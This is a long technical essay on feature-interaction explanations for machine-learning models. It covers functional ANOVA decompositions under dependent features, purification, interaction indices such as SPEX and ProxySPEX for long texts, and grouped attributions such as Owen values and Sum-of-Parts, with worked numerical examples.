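The formula fails for dependent features even if the function is additive. König and colleagues imagine an exam in which homework and studying add 4 points each, and 75% of students do both or neither. The average score is 4. Students who did the homework average 7 and the others average 1, so the formula gives homework an effect of 3 for those who did it and −3 for those who didn't. It gives studying the same effects.

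A student who did both scores 8, but 4 + 3 + 3 is 10, so the formula adds an "interaction" of −2. For a student who did neither, the interaction is +2. As with conditional Shapley values, each feature gets credit for predicting the other, and the interaction only cancels that credit. For homework, the credit is 2 points of the 6-point gap between students who did it and students who didn't. The variances of the three terms also no longer add up to the variance of the scores. They are 9, 9 and 3, while the scores have a variance of 12.

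### A weaker rule

Stone (1994) and Hooker (2007) developed a generalised functional ANOVA for dependent features. Each term has to be uncorrelated only with functions that use some, but not all, of its features, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. With two features, the interaction must average to zero at every value of x₁ and at every value of x₂. The main effects must average to zero over the data, but they may be correlated with each other.

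For the exam, this gives homework and studying an effect of 2 or −2 each, with no interaction. In general, a set of features gets an interaction only if terms for smaller sets can't account for the output. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that Hoeffding's formula gives the correct terms for all functions only if the features are independent.

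They also split the variance, giving each term its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms. In the exam, each feature gets 4 from its variance and 2 from its covariance, and the two shares add up to 12. A feature's share can be negative if its contribution tends to offset the others, so these shares aren't ordinary percentages. Hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and Il Idrissi and colleagues note that a different choice could lead to a different decomposition.

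The terms are unique only if the features are not too closely dependent. Stone and Hooker assumed that the features fill a box and that their joint density lies between two positive constants everywhere in it. Chastaing and others (2012) allowed unbounded features, as long as the joint density is everywhere at least a fixed fraction of what it would be if any group of features were independent of the rest. Il Idrissi and colleagues set more abstract conditions. For two features, these amount to requiring that the correlation between any function of one and any function of the other stays below some fixed number less than 1. Two normal features with a correlation of 0.9 meet this requirement but fail both earlier ones.

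### Moving main effects out of an interaction

Even a model with explicit interaction terms may not satisfy these rules. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show how to correct such a model without changing its predictions. They define a pure interaction as the part of a term that functions of fewer features can't express.

The method works on models whose terms are tables of numbers, as in tree-based models. The table for the interaction between x₁ and x₂ has a row for each value of x₁ and a column for each value of x₂. The method averages each row, weighting the cells by how common they are in the data, then subtracts that average from each cell in the row and adds it to the main effect of x₁ at that value. It does the same with the columns and x₂, and repeats both steps until every row and column has a weighted average of zero.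 If a model has interactions among more than two features, the method starts with the largest sets of features and works down.

In tests with uniform or random weights, the first pass moved nearly everything. Strong dependence slows the process. For two binary features with correlation ρ, each later pass leaves ρ² of the remainder unmoved, which is 25% at ρ = 0.5 but 96% at ρ = 0.98.

Purification can change the interpretation a great deal. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the original interaction between latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, but this disappeared after purification. Lengerich and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier simulation with genetic variants, which had suggested that random forests are bad at finding interactions. One dataset had a target of x₁x₂ and another had x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The pure interaction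 is equally strong in both, but the main effects are three times as large in the second. They reach the less pessimistic conclusion that the forests were better at finding interactions between features with strong main effects.

### The same function under different data

The weights in the averages come from the data, so the pure interaction does too. For the AND of two features that are each 1 half the time, it depends on how often they agree:

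| Cases in which the features agree | Interaction when they agree | Interaction when they differ | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | −0.125 | 43% |
| 50% (independent) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 33% |
| 75% | 0.125 | −0.375 | 20% |
| 99% | 0.005 | −0.495 | 1% |

The function is the same in every row, and so is its departure from additivity, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 1. The data determine only how the decomposition spreads this departure over the four combinations of feature values. If the features almost always agree, nearly all of it falls on the combinations where they differ. These hardly ever occur, so the interaction explains almost none of the variance.

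Products of continuous features behave in the same way. Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021), in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, point out that x₁x₂ is a pure interaction only if the features average zero and are uncorrelated. König and colleagues work out the case of two standard normal features with a correlation of ρ. The main effect of x₁ is then

ρ(x₁² − 1)/(1 + ρ²)

and the same holds for x₂. The pure interaction is the remainder, and its share of the variance is ((1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²))². That is 100% for independent features, 36% at ρ = 0.5 and 1% at ρ = 0.9. The squares take over as the correlation rises, as in the survey data on parents' education.

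This main effect differs from all three curves compared earlier for the same function. At ρ = 0.8, it rises by about 1.95 as x₁ goes from 0 to 2.

In practice, people have to estimate the weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies and a mixture of the two. In models trained on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, this choice strongly affected the size of some main effects. An auditor who reports such effects therefore also needs to report the weights.

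Someone who wants to describe the function alone could fix the weights in advance. Il Idrissi and colleagues propose a measure that does this by computing interactions on an artificial dataset where each feature keeps its distribution but is independent of the others. For AND, this measure always gives a third. But it relies on the function's output for off-distribution inputs, so it has the problems already described for marginal Shapley values.

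### Formulas and algorithms for dependent features

For a long time, nobody had an explicit formula for the terms when features are dependent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, found one for binary features. The term for a set S is a constant times

±1 / P(x_S)

where P(x_S) is the probability of that combination of values, and the sign depends on whether an even or odd number of them are 1. Multiplying the term by the probability leaves only plus and minus signs, which cancel in every row and column, as hierarchical orthogonality requires. This explains the table for AND. When the features agree 75% of the time, each matching combination is three times as common as each mismatched one, so the interaction is a third as large there.

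The remaining step is to solve a system of linear equations for the constants, one for each of the 2^d sets of features. With 20 features, there are about a million constants.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to features with more than two categories. The full decomposition took half a second for a table with 1,728 possible combinations of feature values and 54 seconds for one with 12,960. Both tables contain every combination equally often, so their features are independent and the tests don't show how well the method handles dependence.

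For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with densities and the signs with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wavy curves. The paper proves that every function has a unique and stable expansion of this form, under the same conditions on the density as Stone and Hooker. Because the expansion has infinitely many constants, software has to cut it off somewhere. It also has to estimate the densities, and it is not yet known how fast such estimates improve with more data. In the paper's experiments, terms for one or two features often captured most of the variance in a model's output.

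Purification requires the distribution of the features, which is hard to estimate when there are many of them. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) avoids this for tree-based models by decomposing one tree at a time. TreeHFD divides the feature space into a grid using all the thresholds at which the tree splits each feature. It then finds terms that are constant within each grid cell, add up to the tree's output and meet the required zero-average conditions over the training data. Summing the results over all the trees gives the model's decomposition.

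Hierarchical orthogonality holds exactly for each tree but only approximately for the sum of the trees. If no tree contains an interaction between two features, the decomposition doesn't either. TreeSHAP can also split a model into main effects and interactions, but Bénard found that its curves were noisier and that its main effects were sometimes mixed with interactions.

TreeHFD has more trouble with sparse data. Bénard argues that the method still works when some combinations of input values never occur, because every final region of a tree contains at least one training case. But the grid is finer than those regions, so some of its cells can be empty. In their paper on categorical inputs, Ferrere and colleagues write that TreeHFD is practical only for shallow trees. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition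 for dependent inputs as a difficult open problem.

### How much do interactions and dependence contribute to accuracy?

König and colleagues use pure interactions to separate two reasons why features can predict better or worse together than their separate scores suggest. Let v(S) be the variance of the best prediction from the features in S, which they call the predictive power of S. They write the best prediction from two features, or two groups of features, as g₁ + g₂ + h, where g₁ and g₂ are the main effects and h is the pure interaction. Their DIP decomposition ("disentangling interactions and dependencies") is

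v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) = Var(h) − Dep

Dep = Var(E[g₁ | X₂]) + Var(E[g₂ | X₁]) + 2 Cov(g₁, g₂)

The left side is the joint predictive power minus the two standalone powers. Var(h), the interaction part, can only add to joint power. The first two terms of Dep, the dependence part, measure how well each group predicts the other's main effect, and the last term measures whether the main effects rise and fall together. For the exam, the left side is 12 − 9 − 9 = −6, there is no interaction, and Dep is 2 + 4 = 6.

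Dependence can also make features more useful together. Suppose homework adds 4 points and a review session adds 2, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session, and only 25% do both or neither. Students who attend then score no better on average than those who don't, so attendance alone has no predictive power. The two features together have a predictive power of 3, while homework alone has 2.25. Dep is 1.25 − 2 = −0.75. The function is additive, so the extra 0.75 comes entirely from dependence, and a score that labelled every gain from combining features as an interaction would be wrong here.

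The formula also explains why the two situations in the earlier example had identical scores. In the second situation, the target is x₁ + x₂ + √6x₁x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. As shares of the target's variance, the interaction part is 0.26 and the dependence part is 0.07 + 0.19, so they cancel. The variance of the product term alone is 71% of the target's, but main effects can express most of it using the squares of x₁ and x₂.

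Strong correlation doesn't always produce a large dependence part. In another example, two numbers from 0 to 99 always share their first digit, and the target is the sum of their last digits. The numbers are highly correlated, but Dep is zero because the shared digit is irrelevant to the target. The main effects are not unique here, because adding any function of the shared digit to one curve and subtracting it from the other leaves the prediction unchanged. Doing so changes the individual terms of Dep but not their sum, so the split between interaction and dependence can be well defined even when the separate curves aren't.

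For real data, König and colleagues compare one feature with all the others. The usual score is the predictive power lost when a model is refitted without the feature, and it equals v(feature) + Var(h) − Dep. They used this breakdown to get the California house price result described at the start. Var(h) gives longitude and latitude the highest scores, while Dep lowers the score of ocean proximity. Income also predicts prices well alone, but Dep makes its score low.

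In a dataset of 6,496 wines, residual sugar had one of the highest scores but predicted quality poorly on its own. Sugar makes wine denser, and sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so each masks the other's effect unless the model includes both. Citric acidity scored close to zero despite being one of the best single predictors, largely because volatile acidity carries similar information.

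The method needs only three extra model fits per comparison, however large the groups are. It aims to describe the best possible prediction, so its accuracy depends on how close the fitted models come to that prediction. If the additive model fits poorly, some of its error will look like an interaction.

### Combinations that never occur

The uniqueness results for binary and categorical features require every combination of values to have a positive probability. Ferrere and colleagues say in their Boolean paper that this rarely holds in practice, and in their categorical paper they study cases where it doesn't. When some combinations have zero probability, the terms can be ambiguous, as the separate effects of two identical features are. They call this ambiguity "a geometric property of the data support", and it affects any decomposition of this type.

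Their algorithm handles it by considering main effects first, then pairs, and so on, skipping any term that the terms already chosen can reproduce. The result therefore depends on column order. In one test, x₃ was always equal to x₂ and the model computed the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃. The decomposition left out x₃, as intended, although the model uses it. If x₃ had come before x₂ in the table, the decomposition would have left out x₂ instead.

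Ferrere and colleagues' terms may not be hierarchically orthogonal when some combinations of categories are missing, although their paper also states that this property holds for any data. For example, if two features have three categories each and their last categories never occur together, the positive and negative values in a pair term no longer cancel. The term's average is then not zero, and the term contains part of the constant.

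A simple decomposition is also hard to interpret when the data are sparse. In a dataset of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly. But the data cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁴ possible feature combinations, so the close fit is weak evidence that the classifier is additive outside the data. On poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3% of the variance, because a hand's value depends on how its cards match and no card has much effect by itself.

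Images have far more possible interactions than any dataset can determine. Ferrere and colleagues decomposed a network's predicted probability that a handwritten digit is a 3, with every pixel either black or white. Main effects explained 54% of the variance. Adding interactions between nearby pixels, up to 10,000 terms in all, raised this to 86%. But the 673 pixels that vary form about 226,000 pairs, and there are only 60,000 images. If even a third of the pairs had their own terms, there would be more terms than images, and infinitely many sets of coefficients would fit equally well. Using only nearby pixels is a sensible way to choose among them, but it doesn't follow from the data. More images would help, but many combinations of pixels would still be missing because they never occur in handwriting.

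Text is even sparser. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. In English, "hoc" rarely appears without "ad" before it. If a classifier responds to "ad hoc", a decomposition could attribute the response to "hoc" alone or to the pair of words. These two decompositions differ only on texts that contain "hoc" without "ad", so ordinary texts give little basis for choosing between them.

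Choosing the distribution instead of taking it from the data can make the terms unique. For a single text, an explanation method can keep or mask each word independently with a probability of one half. The inputs are then independent, so Hoeffding's original formula applies and the interactions are well defined. They describe how the model responds to masked versions of that text, most of which are off-distribution, so the terms may change with the choice of mask. The number of versions also doubles with each added word, so a text of 20 words has about a million.

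## Can interactions be found and reported for long texts and images?

Masking words at random makes the interactions within a text well defined, but not easy to find. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and about 75 million groups of five. An explanation can report a text's interactions only if nearly all of them are negligible and the rest can be found without checking every group.

### Additive models with pairs

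For tables, the usual approach is to add functions of two features to a GAM:

g(E[y]) = β + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each pair function can be plotted as a heat map, though it needs purifying first if the features are dependent. With D features there are D(D − 1)/2 pairs. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that models with a neural network for every pair ran out of memory above about 100 features. Their method fixes the number of curves and heat maps in advance, for example 500 of each, and selects the features that go into them during training.

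In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) also allow larger groups. They train an ordinary network, measure the interactions in it, and consider a group only if enough of the smaller groups inside it interact strongly. On hospital records with 30 features, the model with single features scored 0.848 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). Adding pairs raised this to 0.855, and adding groups of up to five raised it only to 0.856. Single-feature effects and a few pairs were enough for this table, but texts are different.

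### One number for each combination

Suppose a classifier reads the review "Fun, not bad" and gives these log-odds of a positive verdict when some of the words are masked:

| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| fun | 2 |
| not | 0 |
| bad | −2 |
| fun, not | 2 |
| fun, bad | 0 |
| not, bad | 2 |
| fun, not, bad | 4 |

The Shapley values are 2 for "fun", 2 for "not" and 0 for "bad". The word "bad" therefore appears to do nothing, although masking it would lower the output from 4 to 2.

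An interaction index gives numbers to combinations of features as well as to single ones. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses these numbers by regression so that, for any set of kept words, the numbers for the words and combinations in that set add up to roughly the model's output. The regression gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full, and all the numbers must add up exactly to the change in output from the fully masked text to the original. If only single words get numbers, the results are ordinary Shapley values. Allowing pairs too describes the review much better, with 2 for "fun", −2 for "bad", 4 for the pair "not" and "bad", and 0 for everything else.

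Other indices exist because the conditions that single out the Shapley value no longer determine a unique answer once combinations of features get their own numbers. Tsai and colleagues get a unique answer by also requiring that the numbers come from such a regression.

Faith-Shap is hard to compute for long inputs because it requires a number for every combination of features up to the chosen size. For groups of up to three, there are 1,350 numbers with 20 features and 166,750 with 100. For groups of up to five, there are about 79 million with 100 features. An exact calculation also requires the model's output for every possible mask, about a million for 20 features. Benchmarks for these indices have therefore mostly stopped at about 20 features, although computing pairs alone is feasible for somewhat longer inputs.

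### Searching for the large terms

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the combinations. They treat the model's output as a function of on/off switches, one per word, and write it in the form used earlier for AND. Let s be +1 for a word that is kept and −1 for a word that is masked. Then the table above is

output = 1 + s_fun + s_not + s_not·s_bad

The products are called parities because a product is +1 when an even number of its words are masked and −1 otherwise. Three words have eight possible parities (counting the constant), and four of them have a coefficient of zero here. SPEX assumes that a long text also has only a few large coefficients among a vast number of possible ones.

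SPEX finds them by running the model on a structured set of 256 masks. The outputs yield 256 numbers, each the sum of many coefficients. If large coefficients are rare, most of these sums contain at most one large coefficient.

SPEX then identifies which words that coefficient belongs to. It runs the same masks again with some of the switches flipped. Flipping a word's switch reverses the sign of every parity that contains the word. In the example, the last coefficient changes sign if we flip "not" or "bad" but not if we flip "fun", so it belongs to the pair "not" and "bad". SPEX flips many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code. For a text of 100 words, it needs about 40 repeats to identify combinations of up to five words, whereas flipping one word at a time would take 100. The code can also tolerate some wrong signs if the combination is smaller. SPEX subtracts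 each coefficient it finds and then rechecks the sums that contained more than one.

Kang and colleagues use three such sets of masks, requiring 31,488 model runs for a 100-word text. That is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ runs needed to try every possible mask, but it is still a lot of computation to explain one output of a large model.

### Learning the masks with boosted trees

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of language model runs. It masks random sets of words, records the model's outputs, and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs from the masks. The trees' parity coefficients can then be calculated exactly, without running the language model again.

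The calculation starts from the leaves. At each split, it adds the average of the two branches to half their difference times the s of the word at that split. Suppose one tree outputs 0 if "bad" is masked, 2 if "bad" and "not" are both kept, and −2 if "bad" is kept and "not" is masked. The split on "not" gives 2s_not. The split on "bad" combines this with 0, so the average and half the difference are both s_not, and the tree equals s_not + s_not·s_bad. A second tree that outputs 2 if "fun" is kept and 0 otherwise equals 1 + s_fun. The full formula is the sum of the two trees.

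ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and can refit them to the recorded outputs.

Boosted trees are well suited to finding interactions that are hierarchical, meaning that when a combination of words has a large coefficient, so do the combinations with one word fewer. Butler and colleagues checked for this pattern in film reviews and captioned images, and found that on average more than 80% of those smaller combinations also had some of the largest coefficients. But a detector that responds only to a complete three-word phrase would look perfectly hierarchical too, because the AND of three words has equally large coefficients for all eight parities. The pattern therefore doesn't show that parts of a phrase matter by themselves. The trees did worse on artificial functions made only of five-word parities.

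The coefficients also describe the trees, which can differ from the model. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) correct for this by estimating interactions in the trees' errors. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets. But the correction gets noisier with more features and larger combinations, so they recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. For long texts, users mostly have to rely on the trees being accurate.

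### How much do single effects miss?

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews, classified by DistilBERT, and on two sets of questions answered by a small Llama model. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage, and HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles. The features were words, or sentences in the case of HotpotQA. The table shows R², the share of the variance in the model's output that each surrogate explained on new random masks:

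| Dataset | Features per input | Best additive surrogate | With all pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.62 | Not feasible | 0.76 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | Not feasible | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | Not feasible | 0.63 |

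They also report results for reviews of more than 1,000 words. But DistilBERT normally reads at most 512 tokens, so many of those words probably couldn't affect the output.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the same three datasets, with 256 to 512 words or 64 to 128 sentences per input. They also used captioned photographs from MS-COCO, with 60 to 85 words and image patches. For an additive comparison, they fitted a LASSO with one weight per feature. They used about 4,900 to 19,700 masks for a 300-word review. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average. On the reviews and photographs, it was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs, which made it three to five times faster overall. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

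The LASSO improved with more masks at first and then levelled off. The plateau indicates how much of the variance is due to single words. Random masking makes the switches independent, so the best additive fit explains exactly that share, as in the AND examples. The share would be two thirds for "Fun, not bad". The rest of the variance must come from interactions, because the masks completely determine the model's output. By this measure, single effects miss about a third of the variance for reviews of 32 to 63 words and about 70% for DROP passages of the same length.

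The same reasoning shows the limits of sparsity. For reviews of 256 to 511 words, SPEX kept about 100 terms, fewer than the number of words, and still did better than one weight per word, but it left 24% of the variance unexplained. Some of that is estimation error, and the rest comes from interactions that SPEX can't find because they are too weak, are too numerous or involve too many words.

Ordinary SHAP values had an R² below zero in most of these tests, which is worse than always predicting the average. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because SHAP gives most weight to texts that are nearly complete or nearly empty, whereas random masks usually remove about half the words.

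### Sparse interactions in recent language models

Other researchers write the output as a sum of AND terms, which count only if all their words are present, and OR terms, which count if any of their words is present. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that the strongest 3% to 5% of these terms reproduced a model's outputs on all masked versions of a question with little error. One of their questions has 13 input words and therefore 16,384 possible terms, so even 3% is about 490 terms. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, give a typical figure of 50 to 150 terms per input, using words sampled from the prompt.

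Whether a function is sparse depends on the kind of term used to write it. An AND of ten words is a single AND term but 1,024 parity terms of equal size. Evidence that a model is sparse in AND terms therefore doesn't directly support SPEX's assumption that it is sparse in parity terms, or vice versa.

Qin and colleagues also cite a theorem that the AND terms together match the model on every masked input. This is true of any function, even a list of random numbers, because there are as many terms as masked inputs. Sparsity, unlike this match, is informative about the model. There is also a proof of sparsity, but *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) explains that it assumes, among other things, that the network makes no real use of extremely large combinations, which is a substantial part of what one would want to prove.

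Qin and colleagues used interaction terms to study why trivial changes to a prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", can affect a model. They compared 50 open models. In their examples, 60% to 80% of the strong terms changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two, even when the answer stayed the same. They conclude that the models' reasoning is less stable than it appears from their answers.

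I would be cautious about that, because the measure itself amplifies small changes.

An AND term for k words is a sum of 2ᵏ outputs, half of them with a minus sign. If each output shifts by a small independent amount, the term shifts by about 2^(k/2) times as much, which is 4 times for four words and 16 times for eight. Kang and colleagues chose parities partly to avoid this amplification, which may also help explain why Qin and colleagues found terms with many words the least stable.

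Zhang and colleagues tracked the terms while fine-tuning several models on labelled examples. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, training mostly removed terms that involved many words, cancelled each other out and didn't appear in other models. Later training added terms of the same kind, and their appearance correlated strongly with a growing gap between training and test loss. This is better evidence that the terms reflect something real, since the loss on complete texts doesn't depend on masking.

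### What masking does to the interactions

All the R² figures above come from artificial inputs. A random mask of a 400-word review nearly always keeps between 170 and 230 words. A surrogate can predict the outputs for these masked texts well and still be wrong about the original review with one word removed. The sparsity results have the same limitation.

Some interactions may come from removing words rather than from the words' meanings. In the example from Leemann and colleagues, BERT gave "perfect" and "perfect perfect" the same log-odds of 2.5 because attention averages over words. If an empty text has log-odds of 0, the interaction between the two words is 2.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 + 0 = −2.5, although the word means the same both times.

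Researchers often interpret a negative interaction like this one as redundancy. Kang and colleagues blurred parts of a photograph to explain why a model described it as "A dog playing with a basketball". Patches of the dog interacted positively with patches of the ball. Different parts of the dog interacted negatively with each other, which Kang and colleagues take to mean that those parts carry overlapping evidence. Butler and colleagues treated training images as features and likewise found negative interactions between near-duplicates.

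But redundancy in the data doesn't determine the sign of the interaction. If "San" and "Francisco" always occur together, classifiers that learned their AND, their OR or their average all give the same outputs on real texts, as with the identical features at the start. Under masking, however, the interaction is +1 for the AND, −1 for the OR and 0 for the average. It correctly describes how the classifier responds to masking, but it doesn't show whether the two words are redundant in the data.

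### Can people use hundreds of terms?

A short list of interactions can be useful. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction between both mentions of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". This interaction pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by rewording those four words.

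A list of two hundred terms is harder to understand than a short one. Parities are also hard to interpret, since a parity of four words raises or lowers the output depending on whether an odd or even number of them are masked. Converting parities to AND terms makes each term easier to read but can make the list longer, because one parity of five words becomes as many as 32 AND terms. Both SPEX papers list human understanding as a limitation.

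The few user studies are not encouraging. In *EUCA* (2021), all participants intuitively understood bar charts of single-feature attributions. In *FINCH* (2025), which adds features to a plot one at a time, all participants struggled with the display of interaction effects, even though they were experienced in machine learning. Three eventually felt they understood it. Neither study tested a list of hundreds of terms. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) called for more user studies and better ways to show interactions among several features.

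A computer can use the terms even if nobody reads them. Butler and colleagues used their surrogate to find the set of words whose removal would change the output most, then removed those words and ran the real model. This changed the output more than removing the words that the LASSO ranked highest. A person then only has to look at the selected words, and can check the result by running the model once.

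## Does it help to explain groups of features, or new features, instead?

Another way to deal with interactions is to change what counts as a feature. In "Fun, not bad", the words "not" and "bad" interact strongly, but the phrase "not bad" simply raises the output. So one option is to group the original features, and another is to replace them with new ones, such as named concepts, whose effects may be easier to separate.

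### One number per group

Groups in images are often superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels with similar colours. In texts they can be phrases or sentences, and in tables, clusters of correlated columns. Group Shapley values use the ordinary Shapley formula but treat each group as a single feature. This takes much less computation. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ possible masks, but if it is divided into 12 phrases that are each kept or masked whole, it has only 4,096.

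In the "Fun, not bad" example, the classifier's log-odds were 2 for "fun" alone, 2 for "not bad" alone and 4 for the whole review. If "fun" and "not bad" are the groups, each gets 2 and they don't interact. Ordinary Shapley values made "bad" look irrelevant. Grouping the words as "fun, not" and "bad" does the same, because the first group gets 4 and "bad" gets 0.

Grouping also helps with duplicated columns. In the exam example, homework and studying each explained 9 units of the variance in scores, and together they explained 12. If v is the variance explained, each has a Shapley value of 6. If the table instead records homework in three identical columns, studying comes first in only a quarter of the orders in which the features can be added. Its value falls to 4.5, although nothing about the exam has changed. When the three homework columns are treated as one group, homework and studying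 still get 6 each.

Owen values divide each group's total among its members. They average each feature's contribution only over orders in which the members of a group become known consecutively.

| Method | Studying | Each homework column | All homework columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, one homework column | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley, three identical columns | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Owen, three identical columns | 6 | 2 | 6 |

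Owen values prevent duplicate features from reducing the credit given to other groups, but they don't solve the problem of dividing credit within a group. For "not bad", they assign 2 to "not" and 0 to "bad", the same as ordinary Shapley values.

### Which features belong together?

Grouping works best when the groups are independent and the model is a sum of functions that each use only one group. If the groups are independent, their marginal and conditional Shapley values are equal, and replacing a whole group with values from another case produces a realistic input. If the model is such a sum, the effect of each group doesn't depend on the values in the others. When both conditions hold, dependence and interaction between features in the same group don't cause problems.

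However, the two conditions can call for different groups. Superpixels mainly follow dependence, since they group neighbouring pixels that look alike. A dog's eye and snout may be in different superpixels even though a classifier responds to them in combination. In "Ann loved it, Bob hated it, and I agree with Ann", the words that interact are at opposite ends of the sentence, so dividing it into phrases separates them. If we merge every feature with those it depends on or interacts with, the whole input may become one group.

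In *Neural Additive Image Model*, Reuter, Thielmann and Saefken (2024) treat a whole photograph as one feature. Their additive model of Airbnb prices has a curve for each table column and one term for the host's photograph. A photograph has no natural axis to plot that term against, so they convert it to a code that a generative model can turn back into an image. They then move gradually from one photograph's code to another's and show how the image term changes.

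They can also change one attribute, such as how chubby the host looks, by moving the code in the direction a linear classifier uses to recognise that attribute. This direction is made up of the classifier's weights, some of which may be on suppressors, so moving the code along it could also change other things in the picture.

For tables, Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, score a cluster of correlated columns as a unit. They centre each feature and the model's output, then multiply the two in each case. A feature's score is

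½(1 + N/D)

where N is the sum of these products and D is the sum of their absolute values. The score is 1 if the feature and the output are always on the same side of their centres, 0 if they are always on opposite sides, and ½ if there is no tendency either way. For a cluster, N and D are totals over all its members, so two identical columns together get the same score as one.

This makes a cluster's score a weighted average of its members' scores. Two sensors with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 could average 0.5 and look irrelevant, although both closely follow the output. Each feature of an XOR would score about 0.5, and so would the pair, so this grouping doesn't reveal interactions. The score also measures how features move with the output, which can differ from how the model uses them.

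### Do groups remove the error?

You et al. give a theoretical argument for explaining groups of features. Besides the insertion test described earlier, they analyse a deletion test, which removes a set of features from the full input and compares the change in output with the sum of the removed features' attributions. If the model computes the AND of d features and all are present, removing any one or more of them changes the output by 1. No list of attributions can add up to 1 for every such set.

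They prove a lower bound on the total error over all sets and calculate it for 2 to 20 features. From a curve fitted to these results, they conjecture that it grows exponentially. As with the insertion test, interaction causes the error, not correlation.

The average error per set again shrinks as the total error grows. According to the fitted curve, it falls from about 0.23 with 10 features to 0.18 with 20. An exact calculation also shows that when the number of features, d, is even, giving each one an attribution of 2/d minimises the total error. The average error is then roughly 0.8/√d, which approaches zero as features are added.

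This seems to contradict the earlier finding that an additive fit explains almost none of the variance of a large AND, about 1% for 10 features and 0.002% for 20. In the deletion test with 20 features, each attribution is 0.1 and a typical set contains about ten features, so the sum is usually close to the correct answer of 1. But predicting 1 for every set would give no error, so the attributions do worse than a constant. The share of variance shows this because it compares the fit with a constant, which makes it better evidence against single-feature explanations than the growing total.

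The result also depends on the test. For the same AND, giving every feature an attribution of zero results in a total error of only 1 on the insertion test.

You et al. then prove that groups of features can reduce both errors to zero. Their insertion test counts a group's contribution only when all its features are present, and their deletion test removes that contribution as soon as one feature is missing. Each contribution therefore behaves like a logical AND of the group's features, and a function that is a sum of m products needs at most m groups, which may overlap.

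For the AND of all d features, the only group needed is the whole input, so the error-free explanation is that the whole input contributed 1. This is correct but nearly restates the function. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find suitable groups.

### Learning the groups

Their model, Sum-of-Parts, learns which groups to use for each input. It has three components:

- A group generator scores the image patches or word tokens and forms up to 20 groups, each containing the top 20% according to a different set of scores.
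- A backbone, which is an existing network with fixed weights, makes a prediction from each group with everything else set to zero.
- A group selector gives each prediction a weight, often zero, and the weighted predictions add up to the output.

The generator and selector learn from the final labels, so nobody has to mark the correct groups. The selector's weights sum to 1, so the output is an average of the groups' predictions rather than a sum, as in the theorem. For example, if two products each contribute 1, the output should be 2, but averaging two groups that each predict 1 gives 1. The difference matters less for classification, where the model only has to rank the labels correctly.

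| Model | ImageNet-S photographs (error) | MultiRC reading questions (error) | Cosmological maps (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted backbone | 9.7% | 31.8% | 0.009 |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7% | 36.6% | 0.025 |
| One group, chosen by SHAP | 30.6% | 45.5% | 0.028 |
| BagNet | 50.1% | – | – |

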